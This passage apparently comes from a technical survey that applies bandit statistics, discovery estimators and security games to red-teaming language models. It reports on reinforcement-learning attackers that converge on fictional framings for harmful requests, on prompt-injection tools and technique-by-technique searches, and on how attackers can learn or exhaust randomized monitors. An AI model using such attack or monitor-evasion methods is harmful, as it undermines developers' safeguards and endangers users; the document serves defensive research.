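The model assumes that rewards change regardless of what the player does, which is false when the developer patches in response to findings. If the developer patches a family of attacks as soon as anyone reports it, the rule treats that family like the second coin, because whatever the attacker learns will soon be useless for further attacks. Yet this is the most valuable kind of finding for the developer, and it stops being useful for attacks because the developer acted on it. A red team that works for the developer should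 therefore discount only the changes that would have happened anyway.

### Estimating what is still undiscovered

Neither method so far can say anything about techniques that nobody has thought of listing. There is a surprisingly simple way to estimate how often they will turn up:

chance that the next success uses a new technique ≈ techniques seen exactly once / number of successes

The Good-Turing estimator estimates the probability that the next successful attack will use a technique the red team hasn't seen before. If 6 techniques appear exactly once among 200 successful attacks, the estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

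To see why the estimate works, suppose that one technique accounts for a share *p* of the attacker's successes. The chance that it is absent from the first *n* successes and then appears in the next is p(1−p)ⁿ. Its expected contribution to the estimate is the chance that it appears exactly once in *n* successes, divided by *n*, which is p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. These two quantities are nearly equal, and so are their sums over all techniques, however many there are and however rare. On average, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or half a percentage point here.

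Any single estimate can be much further off. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives an error margin that holds for every possible mix of techniques. For 200 successes and 95% confidence, the margin is about 36 percentage points, so it guarantees only that the true chance is below 39%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 28,000 successes. The error is usually far smaller, but a count of 6 could easily have been 3 or 10 by luck.

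### Good-UCB

Bubeck and colleagues built a search rule on this estimate for a problem in electricity grids. An operator has perhaps half an hour to find which of more than 100,000 combinations of faults could bring the grid down, and can simulate only a fraction of them. Several programs can each generate candidates at random. The operator gains nothing from finding the same dangerous combination twice, and has to decide which program to use next.

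A developer with several attack tools or groups of testers has much the same problem. Good-UCB asks the source with the highest index:

index = (techniques produced exactly once, by this source alone) / (attempts by this source) + C √(ln(4t) / attempts by this source)

Here *t* is the total number of attempts and C is a constant that sets how much to favour sources with little data. Suppose tools X and Y have each made 400 attempts. X succeeded 200 times, and 6 techniques appear exactly once among its successes. Y succeeded 40 times, and 8 techniques appear exactly once. A rule that maximises successes picks X, which has a success rate of 50% compared with 10% for Y. Good-UCB picks Y because its next attempt has an estimated 2% chance of revealing a new technique, compared with 1.5% for X.

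With the constant used in the proof, about 4.2, the bonus in this example is 0.59 for both tools. That is so much larger than the difference between them that the rule would alternate. In a simulation where useful finds were rare, Bubeck and colleagues used constants as low as 0.02, which would shrink the bonus here to 0.003.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in discovery than in an ordinary bandit problem. If the operator asks the wrong source, the better source still holds its undiscovered items, so later choices can make up for the mistake. Any sensible rule eventually finds nearly everything, and the rules differ only in speed. In one example with seven sources, dangerous items make up 51.2% of what the richest source can suggest, and the share halves from each source to the next, down to 0.8%. According to the formulas for very large problems, taking turns needs twice as many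 requests as the best strategy to bring every source's share of undiscovered dangerous items down to 0.8%, and Good-UCB matches the best strategy. For a red team, these results hold only until a release changes what there is to find.

The proofs assume that no two sources can produce the same item, which isn't true of attack tools. When sources overlap, always choosing the one most likely to produce a new item can be a mistake, even for a searcher who knows every probability. In a small counterexample, one source is certain to produce an item that two other sources also produce quite often. Querying that source first wastes a request that could have gone to a source with items no other source produces. Good-UCB still clearly beat querying each source in turn in a simulation with overlapping sources.

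### How a learning attacker biases the estimate

Böhme brought the same statistics to software testing in *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery". A tester who runs random inputs through a program is like an ecologist who catches animals in a forest. A species can be any feature the tester wants to count, and one input may belong to several species.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) concludes that if a test campaign has exposed no error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one, because an error would be a new species. A red team whose attacks have all failed could reason the same way by sorting the system's responses into kinds. If 5 kinds have appeared exactly once in 1,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt produces a new kind of response, including a first success, is about 0.5%.

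The estimate requires each attempt to be an independent draw from the same distribution, and an attacker who learns violates this. Suppose the attacker with 6 once-seen techniques repeats what works and succeeds with each of them twice more. The record then contains 212 successes and no technique that appears exactly once, so the estimate drops from 3% to zero even though the undiscovered techniques haven't changed.

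The estimate can also be too high. The bandit of Zymet and colleagues never reuses a combination of request and tactics that has succeeded. If a developer counted each combination as a technique, each would appear exactly once and the estimate would stay at 100% throughout the search. Even if the search did not learn, a definition of a technique narrow enough to separate every wording would inflate the estimate, because almost every attack would count as new.

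A red team can address this by reserving a fixed share of its attempts for an attacker that doesn't learn, and counting techniques only among those attempts. The count should restart at each release, since a patch changes which techniques can succeed. Both precautions leave fewer successes to count, which makes the estimate noisier. Even a good estimate describes only the attacker that produced the sample, so an attacker with different habits may find a new technique on the first attempt.

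### Learned attackers narrow

Repetition is a problem for attackers that learn by reinforcement. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with GRPO, which generates a group of attacks for the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their system, AdvGRPO, can also alternate between training the attacker and training the defender. The attackers became effective but ended up presenting almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or a crime novel.

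In November 2026, Tava set out to reproduce and measure this loss in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. An open 14-billion-parameter model attacked a smaller one. In each round, the attacker trained twice on its successes, and the defender then trained once to resist them. The trained attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much these attacks differed from one another in meaning, relative to those the same model wrote before training. A value of 1 means the attacker kept all its initial diversity.

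| Diversity kept (and share of requests where the first attack worked) | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.08 (42%) | 0.67 (92%) | 0.63 (85%) |
| Run 2 | 0.84 (4%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.61 (58%) |
| Run 3 | 0.79 (35%) | 0.79 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

The percentages are for attacks on the original defender, which Tava kept frozen for this purpose. Before training, the first attack worked on at most one of the 26 requests. In the second run, diversity rose to 1.66 after two updates before declining, perhaps because the attacker was still trying things out.

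Tava had decided beforehand to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. All three runs first met this test at round 12. But Tava decided to end the experiment there after seeing all three runs fall below the threshold, partly because of budget. Stopping at a favourable moment makes a result look firmer than it is, especially when the measure fluctuates. In the first run, diversity had climbed from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two updates. A lucky stopping point is unlikely to explain a loss of nearly 40% in all three runs, but it may have exaggerated the size of the loss.

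Length explains some of the loss too. The trained attackers wrote longer messages, up to twice the original length, and long messages are closer together on this measure even when the attacker is untrained. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the attackers kept 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their diversity. That is still a clear loss, but none of the three intervals then lay entirely below 0.75.

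The techniques also changed, with hypothetical or fictional framing growing from 14% of successes across the runs in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, according to automatic labels. By the end, the first run's attacker used this framing for 79% of its successes, while the third run's attacker divided most of its successes among four techniques.

Tava had no comparison run with a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether training against a changing defender caused the narrowing. A changing defender probably isn't necessary for narrowing to occur. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attackers also favored thrillers when they trained against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that stayed the same throughout. Damianakis and Psounis note that OpenAI's GPT-Red also settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

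### Why more randomness did not help

An attacker that has narrowed its range of attacks also chooses its words more predictably. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore tried two remedies that keep the wording random. They trained three attackers, identical except for the remedy, for 200 steps and had each write eight attacks per goal.

| | No remedy | Bonus for randomness | Balanced updates |
|---|---|---|---|
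| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average distance in meaning between attacks | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus rewards the attacker for unpredictable word choices, and grows when the attacker is doing badly. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted it from *PISmith* (2026), a reinforcement-learning attacker for prompt injection, and applied it only to the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each attack, which set its approach. The bonus was hard to tune, and when they raised its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15, the attacker began to write nonsense. At the workable setting, the attacker replaced some of the novels with screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but still presented the harmful request as part of a harmless fictional or professional project. Its success rate fell by about ten points.

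The other remedy, OPEFO, adjusts each training step to keep overall randomness steady. It did this without reducing success, but there was little to correct, and the thrillers remained.

Both remedies work on individual words, but the narrowing happens in the attacker's choice of strategy. GRPO reinforces whatever framing reliably works and does not reward the attacker for trying others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly or varying the attacker's instructions during training, but they tested neither.

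### What narrowing costs the defender

*PISmith* proposes that its attacker could help to train defences. An experiment by a team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH suggests that this can go badly if the attacks are too alike. As Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the team ran PISmith and another tool, RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen.

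| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Hijacked test tasks after training, worst of three attacks | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. But the test was small. The percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and chance alone could fairly easily produce that gap. The researchers had also chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried, which is more convincing.

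They blame repetition, at least in part. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse it on task after task, and by their measure both collections gained little variety after the early part of training. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer passed its own by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. But both tools repeated themselves, so repetition alone may not explain why one collection trained a better defender.

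Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar but much smaller effect found by another group, which added machine-generated attacks to a defender's training data. The attacks clustered around two templates, and the attack success rate for a family the defender hadn't seen rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

The Waterloo group's system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, standard injections worked in less than half a percent of attempts on a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. When nobody attacked it, the hardened agent completed 64.95% of its tasks, slightly more than the original agent's 61.86%, so it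 wasn't safer because it gave up on tasks. These are good results, but Zorz's account doesn't separate the effect of the varied attacks from that of the checking.

### Searching technique by technique

A red team can work through a list of attacks instead of rewarding an attacker for variety and hoping that it appears. AutoPI, the system that Damianakis and Psounis built, takes its list from a published classification of prompt injections with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. For each scenario, a language model writes one injection for every sub-technique. When an injection fails, the same model diagnoses the failure in a separate step and then writes a new variant of the same sub-technique. The search moves on at the first success, or after 529 attempts.

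They compared it with three recent attackers on a standard set of agent tasks, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. One attacker, Climbing the Hill, was trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models, and another, PIMiner, had built a library of strategies.

| | Scenarios broken, at equal computing cost | Techniques with at least one success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
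| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, refining one proven attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's search through the list, but more than 99% of its successes relied partly on a false claim of authority. The two AutoPI rows show the same trade-off within one system. Starting from an attack that already works breaks more scenarios, but nearly all the successes resemble that attack.

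AutoPI's lead in coverage is partly a result of how the comparison works. AutoPI has an advantage because it searches by the same classification that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques, so they also measured how far apart the attacks were in meaning. On scenarios that the standard attack did not already break, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's were equally varied or more so, depending on which language model measured them. When they compared equal numbers of successes, 98 per attacker, AutoPI still led, but its lead was much smaller, at about 23 techniques to 20 instead of 31 to 22.

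Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust commercial model, AutoPI covered nine techniques and the best rival covered seven. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios and the standard attack without any adaptation broke 4, which is too few to rank the attackers.

Testing techniques separately can also expose weaknesses that a general search misses. In a Google test that Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one kind of spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36%. An ideal attacker would do at least as well with more techniques to choose from, so the general attacker must have neglected the one that worked best.

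Measuring coverage can also change how a defence is judged. In the ASPIRE tests, a filter called PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate more than either of two rival defences did, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while one of the rivals, MELON, removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

### A library that grows

When a red team chooses attacks from a list, someone has to keep adding new techniques to it. AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou and colleagues presented in 2025, automates this step. One AI agent reads recent research, implements the attacks it finds, and adds them to a library. Another agent chooses attacks from the library, using a record of how earlier choices turned out.

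In bandit terms, the number of arms grows during the game. An upper-confidence rule handles a new attack family easily because it immediately tries any family with no record. But every addition leaves fewer attempts for retesting the old families after each release. If the worst-case formula of Besbes and colleagues applies, doubling the library raises the unavoidable regret by about a quarter, even if total drift stays the same. A developer who cares about discoveries may accept the higher regret, since one success with a new technique can be worth more than many with an old one, but the library still depends on what researchers publish.

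## What security games say about defending against observers

So far the defender has mostly reacted to findings. A defender can also decide in advance how to divide limited effort among known attacks, but attackers can study that division for weak spots. Security games model this problem. Most of the theory and nearly all of the practical experience come from guards and patrols.

### The Stackelberg security game

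In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg published a model of competing firms in which one firm moves first. In the security version, the first mover is a defender with too few guards to cover every target. The defender commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker observes these probabilities, but not where the guards are on a given day, and attacks the target with the best expected payoff.

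Suppose a developer has one monitor, which can watch a conversation for either data theft or spam, but not both. Unwatched theft does 10 units of harm, unwatched spam does 5, and a watched attack does none. The attacker wants to do as much harm as possible. If the monitor always watches for theft, the attacker sends spam and the loss is 5. If it watches for theft with probability p, the expected loss is the larger of 10(1 − p) and 5p. These are equal at p = 2/3, where the expected loss is only 10/3. At any other p, one of the attacks does more expected harm than this.

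The gain depends on keeping the draw secret. An attacker who can see what the monitor is watching for today will always choose the other attack. The two-thirds split then loses 20/3 on average, which is worse than always watching for theft.

In general, the defender solves

maximise U_d(b(p), p) over all feasible coverages p, where b(p) is the target i that maximises U_a(i, p)

Here U_d and U_a are the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs. Each is p_i times the payoff if target i is covered, plus (1 − p_i) times the payoff if it is not.

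The attacker's gains need not equal the defender's losses. Suppose a spammer gains 3 from unwatched theft and 6 from unwatched spam. If the monitor watches for theft slightly more than a third of the time, the spammer prefers spam and the defender loses only about 5/3. If it watches slightly less than a third of the time, the spammer switches to theft and the loss jumps to about 20/3. At exactly a third, the spammer is indifferent. The standard solution uses this point and assumes that the spammer will choose spam, as the defender prefers. A cautious defender would watch for theft slightly more often, since a small error about the spammer's gains could quadruple the loss.

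Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best commitment efficiently when there are few enough possible deployments to list. For each target, their method solves a linear programme to find the best coverage that would make the attacker choose that target. It then keeps the best of these solutions.

*The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) points out that many attackers do little surveillance, and models of malware in networks usually have both sides move at once. This lack of observation may not change what the defender should do. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), if the attacker can strike only one target and the defender's options meet a fairly mild condition, the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when nobody observes anything. Both splits above are examples, but the result does not generally hold when an attacker can strike several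 targets at once.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The best-known deployment is ARMOR, a program that Pita, Jain and colleagues describe in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to randomize road checkpoints and dog patrols. Before that, they staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated the locations in a fixed order, so an observer could predict the next one.

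Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, collected the evidence that ARMOR worked. In the game model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six on a uniformly random one. That comparison assumes the experts estimated the attackers' payoffs correctly, although the schedules barely changed when the researchers quadrupled the defender's loss from a successful attack. In laboratory games, paid volunteers chose which of several guarded treasures to steal. ARMOR's strategy beat uniform randomization whether the volunteers could observe the guards perfectly, partly or not at all.

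The field evidence is weaker. Seven checkpoint stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, but nobody knows how many the old schedule would have found, and by then a larger budget was also paying for more checkpoints. Police officials and outside experts praised the system. Taylor and colleagues concede that deterrence, one of its main purposes, is generally impossible to measure, because that would require counting attacks that never happened. Switching the system off on some days for comparison would be impractical at best and perhaps unethical.

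An AI developer has the advantage of being able to attack a test copy of its own system as often as it likes, with and without a randomized monitor, and compare the results. This comparison would not show how many outsiders the monitor had discouraged from attacking.

### Poachers who react to past patrols

Wildlife rangers face attackers who strike often, plan little, and are slow to learn of changes in the patrols. *When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) models such attackers as responding to a weighted average of recent patrol strategies instead of the current one.

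A defender can exploit the delay before attackers notice a change in strategy. In one example, a ranger can guard one of two equally important areas each day. Last year the ranger chose at random, so poachers divide their snares evenly. If the ranger keeps choosing at random, the patrols catch 50% of the snares. If the ranger instead guards only the first area for two weeks, while the poachers still act on last year's pattern, the patrols also catch 50%. The poachers then move all their snares to the second area just as the ranger switches to guarding it, and for the next two weeks the ranger catches every snare. The average for the month is 75%.

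A ranger who plans such switches only one round ahead may guard a minor area now in order to catch many snares in a major one next round. When that round comes, the ranger reasons the same way and waits again, so the big catch never happens. Fang and colleagues avoid this by finding a short sequence of strategies and repeating it. If poachers respond only to the previous round, the best repeating sequence of four strategies achieves at least 64% of the best possible result over 52 rounds. The guarantee fails if the poachers recognize the cycle and anticipate the next switch.

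Anti-poaching field tests have measured what rangers find. In a one-month test in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, rangers who patrolled where a computer model predicted poaching found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares. This is good evidence that the predictions were useful, but much weaker evidence about the game theory, because the test didn't measure how poachers would respond to months of such patrols.

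### Learning which attackers are out there

The calculations so far require the defender to know who will attack. *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) relaxes this requirement. In each round, an adversary picks an attacker from a known list of types, and the defender must commit to its coverage before learning which type it faces. Regret is the difference between the defender's total payoff and that of the best fixed coverage in hindsight. The comparison lets each attacker respond to that fixed coverage, so it accounts for reactions as policy regret does, but only within a single round.

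There are infinitely many coverages to choose from, and the loss jumps whenever an attacker changes target. Balcan and colleagues therefore divide the coverages into regions where each type keeps attacking the same target. Within a region, the defender's payoff changes in a straight line, so the best coverage lies at a corner, or a hair's breadth from it. With one monitor facing thieves and spammers, there are only four corners to consider:

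| How often the monitor watches for theft | Loss to a thief | Loss to a spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 10 |
| Just over 1/3 of the time | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| Just over 2/3 of the time | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Always | 5 | 5 |

Only the two middle rows can be best. Watching for theft a third of the time is better if fewer than a third of the attackers are thieves, and otherwise two thirds is better.

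If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, it can calculate how well every strategy would have done that round, including those it didn't use. A standard online learning algorithm then keeps regret to order √(T n² k log(nk)) for n targets, k types and T rounds.

Often the defender learns only which target the attacker chose. If it watches for theft just over two thirds of the time, thieves and spammers both send spam, so the attacks reveal nothing about the mix of types. If it watches just over a third of the time, thieves steal and spammers send spam, so the attacks reveal the types. The algorithm for this case divides the campaign into blocks and uses k randomly timed rounds in each block for tests. Usually no single coverage separates all the types, so the algorithm combines the results of k different tests, chosen so that combining them doesn't increase errors much.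 It then uses the estimates as if it had seen the types. The tests raise regret to order T^(2/3) · nk · log^(1/3)(nk). With two targets, two types, 1,000 rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, this formula gives about 446, compared with about 105 from the formula for a defender who sees the types, both before constants.

Neither algorithm is fast. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) offers a faster one for the first case if the defender has a program that finds the best commitment against a known mix of attackers. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the regret in the second case. Regret grows only as √T, the best rate any algorithm can achieve, even when several attackers arrive at once, each strikes several targets, and the defender sees only its total payoff for the round. The defender still has to know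 the payoffs of every possible attacker type.

All these algorithms also assume that attackers take the best option in the current round. A patient thief could send spam until the defender settles on watching for theft a third of the time, then start stealing, with an expected gain of 6.67 per attack instead of 3.33. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) calls the assumption of a truthful attacker overoptimistic for this reason.

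Changing coverage also burdens the defender, which must reallocate resources each time. *Low Resource-Reallocation Defense Strategies for Repeated Security Games With No Prior Knowledge* therefore measures a strategy's quality by its number of changes as well as its regret. When the defender learns the attackers' types, Balcan and colleagues can use an algorithm that keeps the same coverage for around √T rounds at a time. This also gives attackers time to observe the coverage and respond as the model predicts.

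### Defending without prior knowledge

*Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) assumes neither a list of attacker types nor known payoffs. The defender sees what happens only at the targets it guards, much as a developer who reviews a sample of conversations finds misuse only in that sample. The attacker may behave in any way but can't see the defender's current move.

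The defender keeps a running estimate of how much it would have gained by guarding each target. Each round, it adds random noise to the estimates and guards the targets with the highest totals. In a small share of rounds, it picks from a fixed set of random deployments instead, so it never stops checking any target. Like Exp3, it gives extra weight to results from targets it rarely guards.

Xu and colleagues simulated 10 guards, 100 targets and 1,000 rounds against five kinds of attacker. Average regret per round fell against all five. Without the random checks, it did not fall against an attacker who always struck the same targets or one who responded to the defender's past choices. The full method did about as well as a defender that used a leading model of human attackers and knew their payoffs in advance, but each published curve comes from a single randomly generated game.

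The regret bound covers only ordinary regret against the best fixed set of guarded targets, not policy regret. Xu and colleagues also guarantee that, apart from a term of order √T, the defender gains at least k/n of what it could have gained by knowing every attack in advance, where k is the number of guards and n is the number of targets. In the simulations k/n is 10%, which guarding targets at random would also achieve.

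### Randomizing the checks on an AI system

To apply security games to an AI system, a developer can treat attack families as the targets. The guards are the checks that take too many resources to run on everything, such as human review or a slow monitoring model. Lightweight filters fit the game poorly because, unlike an airport's dogs, which can't cover every terminal, they can all run on every message if the developer accepts the added computation and over-refusal. Randomization is therefore mainly useful for the resource-intensive checks.

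Attackers can learn the odds of these checks more easily than a terrorist can learn a patrol schedule. If the system shows whether it blocked an attempt, an attacker can estimate a coverage probability to within about nine percentage points from 100 attempts. The assumption that attackers are informed is therefore more realistic here than it was at the airport.

But letting the attacker retry without penalty also removes the benefit of randomizing. Suppose the attacker facing the single monitor gets two tries and stops at the first success, and the monitor draws afresh for each try. The attacker can attempt theft first and, if blocked, send spam. The expected loss is 10(1 − p) + 5p², which is lowest at p = 1, where it equals 5. The developer's best option is then to always watch for theft, so randomizing no longer reduces the expected loss from 5 to 10/3.

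The developer can recover some of it by penalizing failed attacks. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) stresses that the usual argument for commitment assumes attackers observe the defender over time before they act. Someone can watch an airport checkpoint without attacking it, but testing a monitor means sending it attacks, and the developer can close the account that sent them. In the example, if the attacker loses an account worth at least 7.1 units with each blocked attempt, watching for theft 59% of the time makes both theft and spam unprofitable, however often the attacker tries. With free accounts, the same attacker would eventually succeed. Account checks and bans may therefore matter more than the exact monitoring probabilities.

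Defenders can also vary the defence itself, which computer-security researchers call moving target defence. A website, for example, keeps switching between software configurations so that attackers can't rely on what they learned about the last one. *Moving Target Defense under Uncertainty for Web Applications* (Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri, 2022) presents a method that learns how to switch. On data from the US National Vulnerability Database, the method matched the best existing ones with much less information about the attackers.

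For a language model, the equivalent would be rotating several monitors with different training. This helps only if they miss different attacks. Suppose each attack fools exactly one of three monitors. Choosing a monitor at random would let a third of attacks through. Running all three and blocking whatever any of them flags would stop every attack, but it would take three times as much compute and wrongly refuse more harmless requests. Neither approach would stop an attack that fools all three.

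### Conversations as Stackelberg games

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) applies the model to individual conversations, representing an attempted jailbreak as a tree of moves. After each prompt, the defender can answer, refuse, or deflect with safer advice. Deflecting keeps the conversation going and gives the attacker another chance. As in MAGIC, the solution is a form of subgame perfect equilibrium.

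But its payoffs are too simple to guide a real product. The defender gets −1 for a jailbreak and 0 for any other outcome, so a defender that refuses every prompt gets the highest possible score. Self-RedTeam's safety theorem has the same problem.

*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) objects to the classical model more generally. Classical games assume fixed payoffs, fully rational players and complete knowledge of the game, which may not suit players who communicate in ordinary language and reason by rules of thumb. The paper's framework instead models the players as language-model agents that reason from prompts, and the paper applies it to targeted phishing. This approach is probably closer to how such attacks unfold, but the developer can't calculate the best defence as directly as in the monitor example.

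### An open-ended list of attacks

An airport has a known number of terminals, but nobody has a complete list of attacks on a language model. If a third kind of attack does 8 units of harm and the monitor doesn't look for it, the attacker can cause a loss of 8 however the monitor divides its time between theft and spam.

Learning doesn't necessarily solve this. Balcan and colleagues prove that if attackers can be of any type, every algorithm has a regret of at least T/2 over T rounds in the worst case, even if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack. In their construction, each attacker is harmless only if the coverage lies within a certain range, and each new range is half of the previous one. The defender can't know which half, so it guesses wrong half the time. In hindsight, a single coverage would have made every attacker harmless.

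This is an extreme case, and a defender may do better when new attacks arrive in a less adversarial way. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009), the defender discovers each weakness only when somebody exploits it, while the attacker can see exactly how the defender has divided its budget. A defender that gradually shifts its budget in response to past attacks can stay within a provable factor of the best fixed defence planned in advance. This result is encouraging for patching in response to findings, although the first use of every new attack still succeeds.

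*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* compares repairs that fix one attack with repairs that fix a whole family. Suppose there are 1,000 working attacks in ten equal families, and the red team tries attacks at random. The developer needs about 7,500 attempts on average to find and fix them all if each patch stops only the reported attack, but about 29 if each patch stops the whole family. Both figures assume that patches work and that later updates don't undo them.

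When longer conversations and new tools keep adding attacks, the same analysis gives a weaker result. The defender eventually fixes each attack, as long as the red team keeps a steady chance of finding it, but may never have all of them fixed at once.

### Copied attacks and the cost of deterrence

Anyone can copy a successful prompt. Chen and colleagues' model can represent the copying as a sudden rise in the number of attackers, because it lets that number change every round up to a fixed limit. Their guarantee still holds, but it compares the defender only with the best fixed coverage, which may also do badly while thousands of people are using the same attack.

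Copying also makes attacks harder to deter. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, attacker and defender race to find the same flaw. The defender finds flaws at rate m and shuts down successful attacks at rate μ. The attacker sees both rates before deciding how much effort to put into searching, and gives up if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is the attacker's gain per day while the attack works, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds the flaw, and c is the cost of that unit. With v = $1,000, r = 0.1 per day and c = $100, the right-hand side is 1. A defender that takes a day on average to find the flaw, and another day to shut down a successful attack, just deters this attacker. So does one that takes ten days to find the flaw but shuts attacks down in 2.4 hours.

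If the attacker can earn 100 times as much by selling the technique to others, the right-hand side rises to 100. The first defender would then lose the race 90% of the time, and would have to do both jobs ten times as fast to deter the attacker again.

Deterrence may not be worth the cost. With the speed of repair fixed, it is the defender's cheapest option only if adding one unit to m costs no more than L × c / (2 × v × r), where L is the defender's loss per day of compromise. If a unit costs more than that, the defender does better to accept some successful attacks. If copying multiplies the defender's loss and the attacker's gain equally, this limit stays the same, but the defender has to buy 100 times as much discovery.

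## How often to patch

An attacker gives up only if the defender closes flaws before the attacker can benefit from them, which is a reason to patch as fast as possible. But the developer has to test every release, and some fixes go wrong. Among security fixes to open-source software, nearly 5% harmed the program and about 7% failed to close the hole completely. A filter written in a hurry also tends to block harmless requests. In addition, a patch shows attackers what the defender knows. If nine variants of an attack stop working overnight and a tenth still works, the attacker learns roughly what the new filter does and doesn't block.

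A simple model shows how these costs balance. Suppose the red team finds f flaws a week, each flaw does d of damage per week until the developer fixes it, and each release costs c. With L weeks between releases, the average finding waits L/2 weeks, so

cost per week = c/L + f × d × L/2

which is lowest at L = √(2c / (f × d)). With two findings a week, $5,000 of damage per flaw per week and $20,000 per release, the best interval is two weeks, at a total cost of $20,000 a week. Releasing every week or every four weeks costs $25,000, so the developer doesn't have to get the interval exactly right.

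Different kinds of patch call for very different intervals. At the same rate of damage, a filter rule that costs $200 to release justifies an interval of 1.4 days, and a retrained model that costs $2 million justifies 20 weeks. A serious flaw can also justify a release of its own. If the flaw does $50,000 of damage a week and a release costs $20,000, the developer should wait for the next scheduled release only if that release is less than three days away. The model leaves out the important harm of over-refusal, which continues after the release until someone notices and corrects it.

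### Patching faster than anyone can measure

Frequent patches also leave less time to measure each version. To tell apart two attack families with success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a red team needs about

[1.96 √(2p(1−p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

attempts on each, where p is the average of the two rates. For rates of 40% and 20%, that is about 81 attempts. Four families then need about 324, more than the 200 attempts in a cycle of the running example. With 50 attempts on each family, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 59%. If the developer patches every 100 attempts, leaving 25 per family, it falls to about a third. The restart batches of 166 attempts that suit an attacker are also too short for this purpose.

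Checking a patch takes far fewer attempts than ranking attacks. About a dozen attempts before the release and a dozen after it are enough to detect a drop in an attack's success rate from 60% to 5%. A team with 200 attempts per cycle can therefore confirm that each patch worked, but can't reliably rank the attacks that remain.

In the running example, an attacker who always knows the best family succeeds in 270 of 1,000 attempts when the defender patches one family every 200 attempts, strongest first. If the defender patches every 100 attempts in the same order, the total falls to 160. If it patches every 100 attempts in the worst order (D, C, B, A), the total is again 270, so doubling the speed makes up for a completely wrong ranking. Slow measurement is therefore a weak reason to delay patches, but it is a good reason to distrust claims about how much safer each new version is.

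### FlipIt and the trouble with fixed schedules

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies timing in isolation. Two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by paying a fee, and each player learns of the other's moves only when making its own. A player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource minus its average spending on moves per unit of time.

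Suppose a defender resets a server every ten days, and breaking in takes effort equal in value to one day of control. An attacker who learns the schedule breaks in right after each reset. Over each ten-day cycle, the attacker gets almost ten days of control for one day's worth of effort, a net benefit of about 0.9 days of control per day.

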